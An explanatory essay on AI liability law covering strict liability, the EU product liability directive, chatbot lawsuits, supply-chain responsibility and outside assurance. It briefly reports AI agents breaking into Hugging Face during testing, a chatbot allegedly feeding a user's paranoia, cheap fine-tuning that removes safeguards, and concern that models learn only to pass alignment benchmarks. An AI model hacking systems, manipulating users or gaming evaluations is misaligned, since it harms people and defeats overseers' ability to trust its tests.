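Liability for abnormally dangerous activities is stricter still, because it does not require a defect. Someone who blasts rock with dynamite must pay for the damage even if the explosives worked perfectly and he took every precaution. The injured person still has to prove the damage and that the activity caused it.

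### How the rules change what a company does

Suppose the testing that cuts the risk from 5% to 2% costs $2 million, and the possible harm is $100 million. The testing is worth doing because it reduces the expected harm by $3 million, from $5 million to $2 million. The liability rule determines whether a company that cares only about profit will pay for it. The table assumes that a court awards full damages whenever it notices that a negligent company skipped the testing.

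| Rule | Expected cost of skipping the testing | Expected cost of testing | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $2m | Skips it |
| Negligence; the court always notices the omission | $5m | $2m | Tests |
| Negligence; the court notices one time in four | $1.25m | $2m | Skips it |
| Strict liability; every claim succeeds | $5m | $4m | Tests |
| Strict liability; half of the claims succeed | $2.5m | $3m | Skips it |

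With these numbers, the company tests under a negligence rule only if a court would notice that it had not tested more than 40% of the time. Under strict liability, the company pays for accidents whether or not a court notices, so it tests to have fewer of them.

But strict liability depends more on victims being able to collect. A company that tests its system still pays for the accidents that testing doesn't prevent, so testing saves it at most $3 million in claims. It will skip the testing if fewer than two-thirds of claims succeed. So strict liability is most useful when victims can easily show which system hurt them but can't easily show what its developer neglected to do. It helps people much less if they never find out that an AI system was involved.

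The economist Steven Shavell identified another difference in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). A negligence rule makes companies take care, but it doesn't make them consider whether to carry on the activity. Suppose a product would earn $3.5 million before the cost of testing and claims. Under negligence, the company spends $2 million on testing, owes nothing for the remaining accidents and makes $1.5 million. Those accidents cost other people $2 million on average, so the release does more harm than good. Under strict liability, the company would have to pay for the accidents too. It would expect to lose $500,000, so it would keep the product off the market. If all the potential victims were customers who understood the risk, they would pay less for the product, which would discourage the release even under negligence. But few users of AI know the risks that well, and strangers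 who might be harmed have no influence on the price.

The worry that strict liability will chill innovation is correct for some products. Suppose the product in the same example also gives $3 million of benefits to people who don't pay for it, for instance because other companies learn from it. It is then worth releasing, but strict liability stops it. Negligence allows the release by leaving accident victims to bear $2 million of losses, which amounts to a subsidy from people who happen to get hurt. A government that wants the product could subsidise it openly instead.

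### Software under the new European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It covers products that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026 and makes manufacturers liable without fault for defective software. According to its recitals, this includes AI systems and software that people use over the internet. The old rules still apply to products already on sale by then, but a substantial modification counts as a new release, even if it happens through an update or an AI system's continuous learning. Disputes about existing chatbots may therefore depend on how much their developers have changed them.

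The pharmacy's customer could sue the pharmacy as a manufacturer, because it put its own name on the chatbot. She could also sue the developer of a defective model inside it. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, she can sue its importer or authorised representative. If nobody can identify a responsible company in the EU, she can ask a distributor to name one or to name its own supplier, and the distributor becomes liable if it doesn't do so within a month. None of them can limit its liability to her by contract, so the low caps that made some promises uninformative have no effect on injuries that the Directive covers.

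Under European Union rules, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. According to the recitals, a manufacturer cannot escape liability for a dangerous product by listing everything that might go wrong. If it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour, it remains liable for harm caused by that behaviour. The manufacturer is also liable for defects that arise after the sale through software it still controls, including a failure to supply necessary safety updates.

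The customer may still face a dispute over whether a product caused her injury. The Directive's recitals exclude information, such as the contents of an e-book, from the definition of a product. In a case under the old rules, a reader hurt herself after a newspaper column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2021 that the newspaper was not a defective product. The pharmacy could argue that its chatbot also gave bad information. The customer could reply that the chatbot is software and that a flaw in its design produced the answer. Her argument seems better because the Directive covers harm that software causes when it runs, but the courts have not yet decided.

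### Getting evidence and proving the defect

The new rules help the customer most with evidence. Once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. If the company fails to do so, the court presumes that its product is defective, much as Grossman's buyer assumed the worst about a missing number. A company with a safe product therefore has good reason to disclose the evidence.

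Courts also presume that a product is defective if it obviously malfunctions in ordinary use, or if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the person suffered, for instance because it lacks legally required logging. Once a defect is established, courts presume it caused the injury if the injury is of a kind that such a defect typically causes.

For AI, the most useful presumption covers claimants who face "excessive difficulties" because a case is technically complex. They need to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the harm, is likely. This lower standard helps in countries whose courts usually demand a high degree of probability, but it may add little where courts already accept proof that something is more likely than not. The European Union says in the recitals that claimants don't have to explain the AI system's specific characteristics or how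 these make the causal link harder to prove. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

The company also has a defence if the most advanced scientific knowledge available at the time could not have revealed the defect. What the company knew is irrelevant. AI developers may often want to use this defence, because their models do things that surprise them. Judges will have to decide whether a defect counts as discoverable when researchers knew that such models behave in unintended ways but nobody could have found the particular fault.

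### Losses that the directive leaves out

The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data that the victim did not use for professional purposes. Companies cannot claim, and individuals cannot claim for property they used only for work. People also cannot claim under the Directive for purely financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination alone, although they may have claims under other laws.

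These exclusions leave out much of the harm that AI does to people who never chose to use it. A job applicant rejected by a biased system has no claim under the Directive. Someone wrongly told that they owe a debt, as Australians were under the Robodebt scheme, would have a claim only if the accusation made them ill.

AI agents that handle money raise the same difficulty for people who did choose them. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a seller of such agents will face strict liability for injuries, but JPMorgan Chase warned in October 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details will have to bear the resulting losses.

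### Which countries have adopted the rules

EU member states must put the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. With less than four months to go, the law firm Reed Smith surveyed all 27 and found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished (*EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). Twelve had draft legislation, seven had taken earlier steps, and the firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

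Germany has since passed its law. The Bundestag scheduled the vote for 8 October (Hausding, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026), and a press release announced the result that week (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). The new rules apply from 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Sweden will be late, because the bill that a parliamentary committee backed on 19 November would take effect only on 1 January 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026). Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

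If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot enforce the Directive against a private company. Judges must still interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as they can, and the injured person may have a claim against the state for its delay, but neither is a good substitute for the new rules.

National laws will also differ, although the Directive aims for uniformity. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reports that Germany and eight other states are keeping the defence for undiscoverable defects, while Finland's draft leaves it out. A Finn could therefore win compensation for a model failure that nobody could have foreseen, even if a German with the same injury did not.

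Finland is less generous on evidence, however. Its draft would let courts decide how a company presents existing evidence, but not order the company to create new documents. That looks hard to reconcile with the Directive's recitals, under which companies are expected to compile new documents from the material they have. Denmark's draft expressly allows courts to order this. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have also used less demanding language for the "excessive difficulties" test, and that courts may have to decide whether this is lawful.

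### The proposal that the Commission withdrew

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive. It would have helped people whose claims depend on proving fault, including claims over discrimination and claims against companies that use AI but don't develop it. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's proven fault had caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

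The European Parliament argued about this withdrawal on 22 October 2026 (Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called it a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, said that people hold the manufacturer liable when a phone charger explodes, and that AI companies should be treated the same way. She wants new legislation that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, disagreed, saying that the EU's AI Act already provides a full set of rules, some of which have yet to take effect. Henna Virkkunen, who leads the Commission's work on technology, has also said that the AI Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents (Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*).

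The phone charger comparison is a weak argument for new legislation, because product liability rules already cover an AI system that injures someone as a charger might. Reviving the 2022 proposal would not extend liability without fault, since claimants would still have had to prove fault. Van Sparrentak's point about testing is better, because a manufacturer is not liable under product liability rules if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. If an American developer's unreleased agent broke into a European company's computers, the company would have no claim under the Directive, partly because the agent was unreleased and partly because only human beings can claim.

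Kokalari's answer does not address compensation. The AI Act lets regulators demand information from developers and fine them, but fines do not compensate the victim. She has a reasonable case for seeing how the Act works before adding to it, but the amendments she steered through Parliament weaken that case because they delayed a core part of the Act.

### Whether a chatbot app is a product

State courts developed most American product liability law with tangible goods in mind. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in Florida after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide following months of conversations with characters on its app. The Tech Justice Law Project, which worked on her case, describes the app in her complaint as psychologically exploitative and marketed to children. The company replied that the app was a service, not a product.

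On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway ruled that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app itself, rather than from ideas or expressions within it. Courts had earlier refused to treat the ideas in video games and *Dungeons & Dragons* books as products, but a Florida court had accepted that Lyft's app was a product in a case where the claimant alleged that it had distracted the driver who hit him. Garcia complained that Character Technologies did not check users' ages, let them report problems or let them exclude indecent content, and that it gave its characters human mannerisms. Conway held that these design choices could support Garcia's claim. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment.

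The ruling is narrower than the title of Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* suggests. The line it draws may also be difficult to apply, because a missing age check is clearly part of the app, but a chatbot displays human mannerisms only through what it writes. Conway decided only that Garcia's case could go ahead. In July 2025 the judge refused to allow an early appeal, and the parties later settled on confidential terms, so no appeal court has reviewed the ruling and other courts are free to disagree with it. Character Technologies has since filed for bankruptcy.

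The next test of liability rules may come in California. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, in which the claimants allege that the company rushed ChatGPT to market without adequate safety testing and gave it a sycophantic design.

In April 2026 a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to dismiss or pause a separate suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself. ChatGPT allegedly told him that she was spying on him (The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). According to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), Seeborg refused because the related state cases would not resolve all of the claims. The ruling therefore doesn't show that ChatGPT is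 a product.

The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal product liability claim. California has taken a smaller step by barring companies that develop, modify or use AI from defending themselves, since January 2026, by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Lawmakers proposed more AI safeguards over the summer and early autumn of 2026, according to Law360's *Product Liability's Regulatory & Legislative Recap So Far*.

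### Treating advanced AI like dynamite

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil argued that courts should treat advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity. Courts would then not need to decide whether AI is a product or what a careful developer would have done. His central reason is that nobody knows how to make the most advanced systems reliably safe, so a serious risk remains even when developers take reasonable care.

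Porcaro reaches a similar conclusion from what AI companies say about their models. The models are getting better at breaking into computer systems and their guardrails are imperfect, so some danger to digital infrastructure will remain whatever precautions people take. His main example is from 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face and several other services during testing. He suggests that the company hosting a model and the person using it could each be liable for the full loss.

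Porcaro admits that courts might not accept the argument. They have traditionally reserved this category for activities that threaten physical injury or property damage, but a hacking agent may only steal data or money. He thinks judges might extend it to attacks that also put people in physical danger, or that state legislatures could broaden it themselves. American courts also tend to exclude activities that many people engage in, and more than a billion people use AI. Advocates could answer that very few companies train or run the most capable models, which is a different activity from asking a chatbot for a recipe.

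Kahn (2026) reports in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that strict liability was gaining support by October 2026, but warns that it could curtail open-source AI. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, cannot see what users do with the model or take it back, and may earn nothing from them. If the developer had to pay for all the harm users caused, it might stop publishing weights.

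That inability to intervene is also part of the risk of publishing a dangerous model, so it is a poor reason for a complete exemption. But free models bring large benefits to people who never pay for them, and strict liability would ignore those benefits. A legislature could limit the rule to models that show dangerous capabilities in testing. It could also borrow from the EU, which exempts open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity but holds a company liable if it builds such software into its product.

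Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Altman has also warned about the dangers of open models. A legal rule might burden OpenAI's open-source competitors more than OpenAI, so his support for one is weak evidence of the company's values. A promise to compensate the victims of its own agents would be better evidence, and OpenAI can make that promise without waiting for a law.

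Kahn also warns that strict liability could lead AI companies to enter their customers' businesses. A developer liable for whatever its customers do with a model may prefer to sell the finished service itself. Less drastic options include charging risky customers more or requiring them to use safeguards.

Catastrophes are a harder problem, because a company can lose no more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer expects to pay only $10 million of it. So it would refuse to spend $20 million a year on a precaution that removed the risk.

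Weil proposes that courts impose punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, when a smaller accident shows that a developer was running a risk of catastrophe. If smaller accidents of this kind have a 1% chance of happening each year, the punitive damages would have to be $9 billion to make up for the missing $90 million. For an accident that did $50 million of harm, that is 180 times the compensation. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten times the compensation or more would be constitutional. The developer might also cause a catastrophe before it had a smaller accident. Weil therefore proposes compulsory insurance as well, so that the developer would pay something for the risk before anyone was hurt.

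## How responsibility is divided along an AI supply chain

Liability rules are easiest to apply when one company made the product that caused the harm. But an AI product usually comes from a supply chain of several companies, and each may be able to blame another.

Suppose a bank offers its customers an AI agent that pays their bills. A customer forwards an $8,000 invoice from her builder. A fraudster has broken into the builder's email and changed the account number on the invoice, so the agent pays the fraudster. The same trick works on 124 other customers with similar bills before the bank notices, and the 125 customers lose $1 million in total.

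### Six parties to one wrong payment

The chain behind this agent includes a fine-tuner (a company that trains an existing model further for a particular job) and a tool provider, whose payment service the agent uses to send money.

| Party | What it controls | What it can know | What it gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Which examples it collects and how it labels them | Where the data came from, but seldom what anyone does with it | A fee for the data |
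| Model developer | The original training, the general safeguards and the release | Its own test results, and how customers use the model if it hosts it | Fees from thousands of businesses |
| Fine-tuner | The extra training for banking | How its version differs from the original in tests | A fee from the bank |
| Tool provider | Which payments its service accepts and what it checks | The payment instruction, but not the conversation behind it | A charge for each payment |
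| Bank (deployer) | Spending limits, confirmation rules, monitoring and whether to offer the agent at all | What the agent does, but little about the model's training | Lower costs and loyal customers |
| Customer (user) | What she asks for and whether she checks the result | What she meant and whom she normally pays | Time |

All six contributed to the loss, though none of their decisions looks outrageous on its own. The data supplier sold payment records in which changed account numbers looked routine. The developer knew that its model was too likely to treat claims in documents as true. The fine-tuner trained the agent to ask fewer questions because customers found them annoying. The payment service did not compare the account number with the builder's name. The bank had recently let the agent pay up to $10,000 without confirmation, and the customer ignored a notification on her phone.

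Real chains can be longer. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) describes an AI financial adviser that combines four specialised agents, each running on its own model. The agents may also consult websites whose operators do not know they are part of the product, because the agents connect to them only while running. A company that rents a model through a cloud provider may have no contract with the model's developer.

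### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Because many officials contribute to a government's decisions, he argued, it is hard even in principle to identify who is morally responsible for the results. He rejected always blaming the person at the top, who may have had no part in the decision. He also rejected blaming the whole organisation, because that treats people who objected like those who pushed the decision through. He preferred to ask whether each official's actions contributed to the outcome, and whether that official had a valid excuse, such as ignorance or compulsion.

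This approach works fairly well for companies too. The fine-tuner is not excused because another contractor would have done the same job. The data supplier has a better excuse if it could not have known that anyone would train a payment agent on its records, but ignorance is a poor excuse for any company that could easily have found out.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied Thompson's idea of many hands to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Programming errors, inadequate testing and missing hardware safeguards all contributed. She counted many hands as one of four barriers to accountability, along with the belief that bugs are inevitable, the habit of blaming the computer, and software companies claiming ownership of their programs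 while refusing liability for them.

*Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023), by Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh, argues that responsibility is harder to assign when the people who contributed to a system work for different companies. A bank's chief executive can order every department to hand over its records, but nobody has that power over a chain of independent companies. Each company can see only part of the chain, and the paper calls the limit of what it can see its "accountability horizon". A bank knows which company fine-tuned its model but may not know whose data the model's developer used, and the data supplier may not know that the bank exists.

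They also point out that a few large companies provide the models and cloud services everyone else depends on. These companies decide how customers can use them and how much information to pass on. So a chain can spread responsibility over dozens of companies even though a handful have most of the power. A developer that declines to tell its customers about a model's weaknesses helps create the ignorance they later use as an excuse.

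### Charging whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed assigning losses without first settling who is most to blame. The law can hold liable whoever could have avoided the harm at the lowest cost, because that party then has a reason to prevent such harm.

Suppose invoice fraud would cost the bank's customers $10 million a year. Its million customers could prevent it by checking every payment themselves, but at $30 worth of time each, that would cost $30 million. The bank could make the agent ask before it pays a new account, which would cost $1 million and prevent 80% of the losses. The developer could spend $6 million training the model to be warier of documents, which would prevent half the losses. The bank is the cheapest avoider, since it would spend $1 million to save $8 million.

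If only the banks are charged, however, the developer has no direct reason to make its model safer, even when the savings would exceed the cost. Suppose the developer supplies ten such banks and they all adopt the confirmation rule. Each bank still loses $2 million a year, for a total of $20 million. The developer's extra training would cost $6 million and halve those losses, saving $10 million. The banks could offer to pay for a safer model, but each would rather let the others pay.

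Courts seldom have figures as clear as these. The developer knows better than anyone what the training would cost and has an interest in exaggerating that figure.

### What the EU's AI Act requires of each company

The European Union's AI Act determines who has to test, document and monitor an AI system, but not who compensates the people it harms. For systems the Act classes as high-risk, most of its duties fall on the "provider", normally the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name.

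Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, which includes the amendments of 2026, another company becomes the provider if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modifies such a system
- changes the purpose of some other system in a way that makes it high-risk.

Paying bills does not by itself make the bank's agent high-risk. But the Act's high-risk list includes assessing people's creditworthiness, so if the bank started using the agent to decide who gets a loan, the bank would become the provider of a high-risk system.

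The original provider would then no longer count as the provider of the bank's version, but it would have to help the bank comply. Under the amendments, this help can include handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving the bank access for testing. The original provider can easily avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

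Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to make written agreements with its suppliers about the information and technical access it needs. Schnurr doubts that such agreements are workable for every website an agent consults. Most websites are free to visit but have no open-source licence, so the exemption for open-source tools does not cover them. He also warns that suppliers may refuse to serve high-risk uses if their obligations are too uncertain. His paper belongs to a series that had support or input from Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from lighter obligations, but his point about websites is hard to dispute.

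Developers of general-purpose models have had their own duties since August 2025, whether or not anyone uses their models for high-risk purposes. They must document each model's capabilities and limitations for the companies that build on it, and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

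A fine-tuner seldom takes on these duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally counts as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Computing power is a poor measure of how much a modification changes the risk. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), removed the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples for less than $0.20.

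### When one of the companies cannot pay

Suppose a court finds the bank 50% responsible for the customers' $1 million loss, the fine-tuner 30% and the developer 20%. Suppose also that the fine-tuner is insolvent. Under *several* liability, each company owes only its own share, so the customers collect $700,000. Under *joint and several* liability, they can claim the full $1 million from any of the companies, which can then try to recover part of it from the others.

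| | Several liability | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| Bank pays | $500,000 | $714,000 |
| Fine-tuner pays | $0 | $0 |
| Developer pays | $200,000 | $286,000 |
| Customers receive | $700,000 | $1,000,000 |

The right-hand column applies where the law requires the bank and the developer to split the missing $300,000 in proportion to their own shares. Where the law has no such rule, the company the customers chose to sue may have to pay all of it.

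Somebody has to bear the fine-tuner's share, and joint and several liability puts it on the other companies rather than on the customers, who had no say in choosing the fine-tuner. The bank chose it and could have asked whether it was insured. The argument is weaker against the developer, which may never have dealt with the fine-tuner, and making it pay $86,000 for somebody else's fault can look unfair. The argument is weaker still against a rich company that was only 1% responsible, which claimants have every reason to sue first.

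Many American states have restricted joint and several liability for that reason. California keeps it for financial losses and medical bills but not for pain and suffering. The EU's new product liability directive makes companies jointly and severally liable, but the directive would not cover purely financial losses like these.

Joint and several liability also means the customers don't have to map the supply chain. They need to find only one solvent company that is liable, and that company has to pursue the others. It can do this much more easily than the customers can, because it has contracts with some of the other companies and can usually afford lawyers.

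### How contracts move the loss

Companies often decide in advance who will bear a loss. Their contract can include an indemnity, a promise to cover the other side's losses, or it can cap or disclaim liability. Barry reports in *AI Terms of Service Hope You Don't Read the Fine Print* that all the major suppliers of AI to businesses disclaim the accuracy of its output and exclude consequential losses. These suppliers typically cap damages at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months.

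Suppose the bank paid the developer $100,000 last year and their contract has such a cap. The customers collect their $1 million from the bank. The cap limits what the bank can recover from the developer to $100,000, half of what the developer owed for its own fault. The bank recovers nothing from the fine-tuner, so it bears $900,000 of a loss for which the court held it half responsible.

Fees are also an odd basis for a liability cap, because they depend on how much a customer uses the model rather than on how much damage it can do. An agent that makes a few very large payments may earn its developer little and still expose the bank to enormous losses.

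Some contracts move losses to the developer instead. Microsoft, OpenAI and other large AI companies have promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over what their models produce. This fits Calabresi's principle, because the developer chose the training data and the customer usually can't inspect it. Copyright claims can be expensive, so the commitment is substantial. But it doesn't cover other losses, such as those of a customer whose AI agent pays the wrong person.

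A liability cap agreed between the developer and the bank does not normally bind a stranger whom the agent harms. The bank's own customers are in a worse position because they have a contract with the bank.

### What JPMorgan's customers agree to

American banks have recently had to decide how to treat outside agents that their customers use, such as Muse, the assistant Meta launched in September 2026. A bank doesn't choose or train these agents. Its position is more like that of the payment service in the invoice example, which receives an instruction without seeing the conversation behind it.

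JPMorgan Chase announced in October that it was blocking outside agents from customer accounts (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*). By March, its *Digital Services Agreement* (2026) already made customers responsible for what such agents do if they let them use their details. The bank will treat an agent's actions "as if they were taken by you personally", even if the agent misinterprets the customer's instructions or exceeds the authority she gave it. She must monitor the agent and, if asked, show that she withdrew her consent in time. The bank accepts no obligation to check whether the agent had her authority.

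Other clauses make these terms hard to contest. Either side can insist on arbitration, unless the customer opts out within 60 days or brings the case in a small claims court. Customers can't join a class action, so those with the same complaint would have to pursue it separately. The agreement also makes the bank's records of a customer's instructions binding unless they contain an obvious error.

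The agreement's restrictions on liability apply only as far as the law allows, and they do not remove any legal duty the bank has to act in good faith and with reasonable care.

The most important of these laws is the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. A consumer who promptly reports an unauthorised transfer usually loses no more than $50, and her bank cannot make her waive this protection. But the Act does not protect her if she gave her card or password to another person who then misused it, unless she had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. CBA, a trade body for American retail banks, argues that the protection may therefore not apply to transactions by AI agents. By contrast, *New Reg E Liability* (Lande, 2026), a law firm's note, warns that agents could dramatically increase banks' liability.

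Much may depend on what counts as another person. The rules under the Act define a person as a human being or an organisation, which excludes software. A bank could reply that the customer gave her password to the company that runs the agent, but that reply is weaker if the agent runs on her own laptop. Lawyers expect the question to end up in court, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that officials also think the law may need clarifying.

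JPMorgan has a reasonable case for excluding some of these losses, because it cannot see what a customer told her agent. A manufacturer's warranty may likewise exclude damage that only the owner could have prevented. But the bank can take some precautions. Its agreement provides for fraud checks on scheduled transfers, and a spokesperson told Hong that the bank blocks outside agents when it detects them logging in with customers' details. If the bank fails to detect one, the agreement still puts the loss on the customer. She may have a claim against the agent's developer, but the developer's disclaimers and liability cap could limit that claim. The contracts can therefore leave the loss with a person who knows less about the agent than its developer and less about payment fraud than her bank.

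The bank's motives for blocking agents are unclear. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, says he is protecting customers from "rogue agents". But an agent that worked perfectly could hurt the bank by moving idle cash to accounts that pay interest. Albu cites an estimate by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn their customers nothing. Paying 3% on that money would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings. JPMorgan does let customers share their account data with outside services, but that fits both the security and the financial explanations, because a service that can only read the data can't move the money.

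Citi and Bank of America have also warned that customers could be liable for agents' mistakes, according to *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (Hindustan Times, 2026). *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports a similar warning from Wells Fargo. When all the big banks disclaim these losses, customers can't use the disclaimers to tell which bank cares more about them, but a bank that offered to share the losses would stand out.

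A bank can also limit what AI assistants can do, which reduces the losses to be divided. Hong reports that the German bank Scalable Capital lets customers use ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to place trades. The customer has to approve each trade, and the assistants can't make payments or withdraw money.

### Models that nobody can recall

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't monitor or recall the copies that others run. If a serious flaw emerges later, the developer can release a better version but can't make anyone install it.

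Responsibility for monitoring therefore has to move to whoever runs the model. The developer remains responsible for testing before release and for the decision to publish, because it controlled both. That decision deserves more care than the launch of a hosted model, because the developer can't reverse it.

When a bank uses an open-weight model, its customers may have one fewer company to sue. The fine-tuner may be an anonymous account on a website. The developer usually supplies the weights "as is", and since it charged nothing, a liability cap set at 12 months' fees would be zero. The bank is then the only party customers can realistically pursue. This is less unfair to the bank because it saved money by choosing a free model without support.

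The AI Act exempts developers of open-source general-purpose models from documenting them for the companies that build on them, unless the model poses systemic risks. But Article 25, read literally, requires a written agreement between the developer and every bank that builds a high-risk system on its model, even banks the developer doesn't know about, because the article's open-source exemption leaves out general-purpose models. Latham & Watkins' *Deciphering the EU AI Act* notes that the Act's general exclusion for open-source AI doesn't cover high-risk systems. So a bank that builds a credit scorer from an open-source model has all the duties of a provider, perhaps with no supplier to help it.

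Open weights do have one advantage for accountability, which is that the bank can keep an exact copy of the model that made a disputed payment. The developer of a hosted model may have changed or retired it by the time a case comes to court, leaving outsiders unable to run and test the version that made the payment.

### Records that trace a failure

A good log of the invoice fraud would record the model version, the document it read, the payment service it called and the confirmation rule in force at the time. A component record, sometimes called an AI bill of materials, would list the models, datasets and software in the product and who supplied them. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically and deployers to keep the logs for at least six months, which is short for a dispute that may take a year to reach a lawyer.

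The log would show that the agent took the new account number from the invoice, and that the bank had raised the payment limit three weeks earlier. The component record would identify the fine-tuner and the original model. An expert could then run both versions on the same invoice 100 times. Suppose the original model pays without asking in 10 runs and the fine-tuned one in 80. About 10 of those 80 payments would have happened without the fine-tuning, so there is roughly an 88% chance that the fine-tuning caused any one of them.

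Records can show who contributed and sometimes what they knew, but a court would still have to judge whether that makes the fine-tuner 30% or 60% responsible.

Records also depend on the companies that keep them. A website that misled the agent may have changed, and a developer may refuse to describe its training data because it is a trade secret. The bank keeps the log even though it is a party to the dispute. Engineers can make a log harder to falsify by including in each entry a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so that a later change breaks the sequence. This works best if someone outside the bank holds a copy of the fingerprints, but it can't recover what the bank never recorded.

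An agent that uses a customer's password may look like the customer to the bank. JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use* therefore require agents to identify themselves and label their traffic. Hong reports that Meta and the AI company Sierra are developing a standard called Poppy, which covers how an agent identifies itself and obtains the customer's permission. If such a standard also let the bank see what the customer had permitted, the bank could stop an agent allowed to spend $500 from paying $8,000. The bank would then have much less reason to treat everything the agent did as the customer's own act.

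## How outside assurance works and when it deserves belief

Logs and component records help only people who can obtain and understand them. Most customers can do neither, so they depend on someone outside the company to check for them. Assurance is an outside party's examination of a claim about an AI system or company, ending in a stated opinion. A good assessor can give customers a reason to believe a company when they could never have found one themselves. An assessor who would approve anything leaves them worse off, because they may now rely on a meaningless opinion.

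### From the claim to the follow-up

An assessor needs a claim that is precise enough to be wrong. The *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, splits its case about misalignment (models pursuing aims that nobody intended) into eight numbered claims, so an assessor can accept some and reject others. One is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that the misalignment the company already knows about will probably do little harm.

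The assessor then needs a standard to judge the claim by, as accountants have accounting rules. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those benchmarks. She worries that people talk of "auditing" and "verifying" before the science can support it. For now, an assessor of such claims works more like a referee for a scientific journal, asking whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

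The company under review decides how much access to give outside reviewers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable models, has worked with different levels of access. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared internal documents, answered written questions and let METR interview its staff. When METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, it saw passages missing from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

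Some assessors also run their own tests. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 completed some that no public model had completed in METR's earlier tests, so the tasks could not establish the upper limit of its abilities. METR therefore relied on past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic to conclude that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. This judgement is reasonable, but it depends partly on what the company chose to share.

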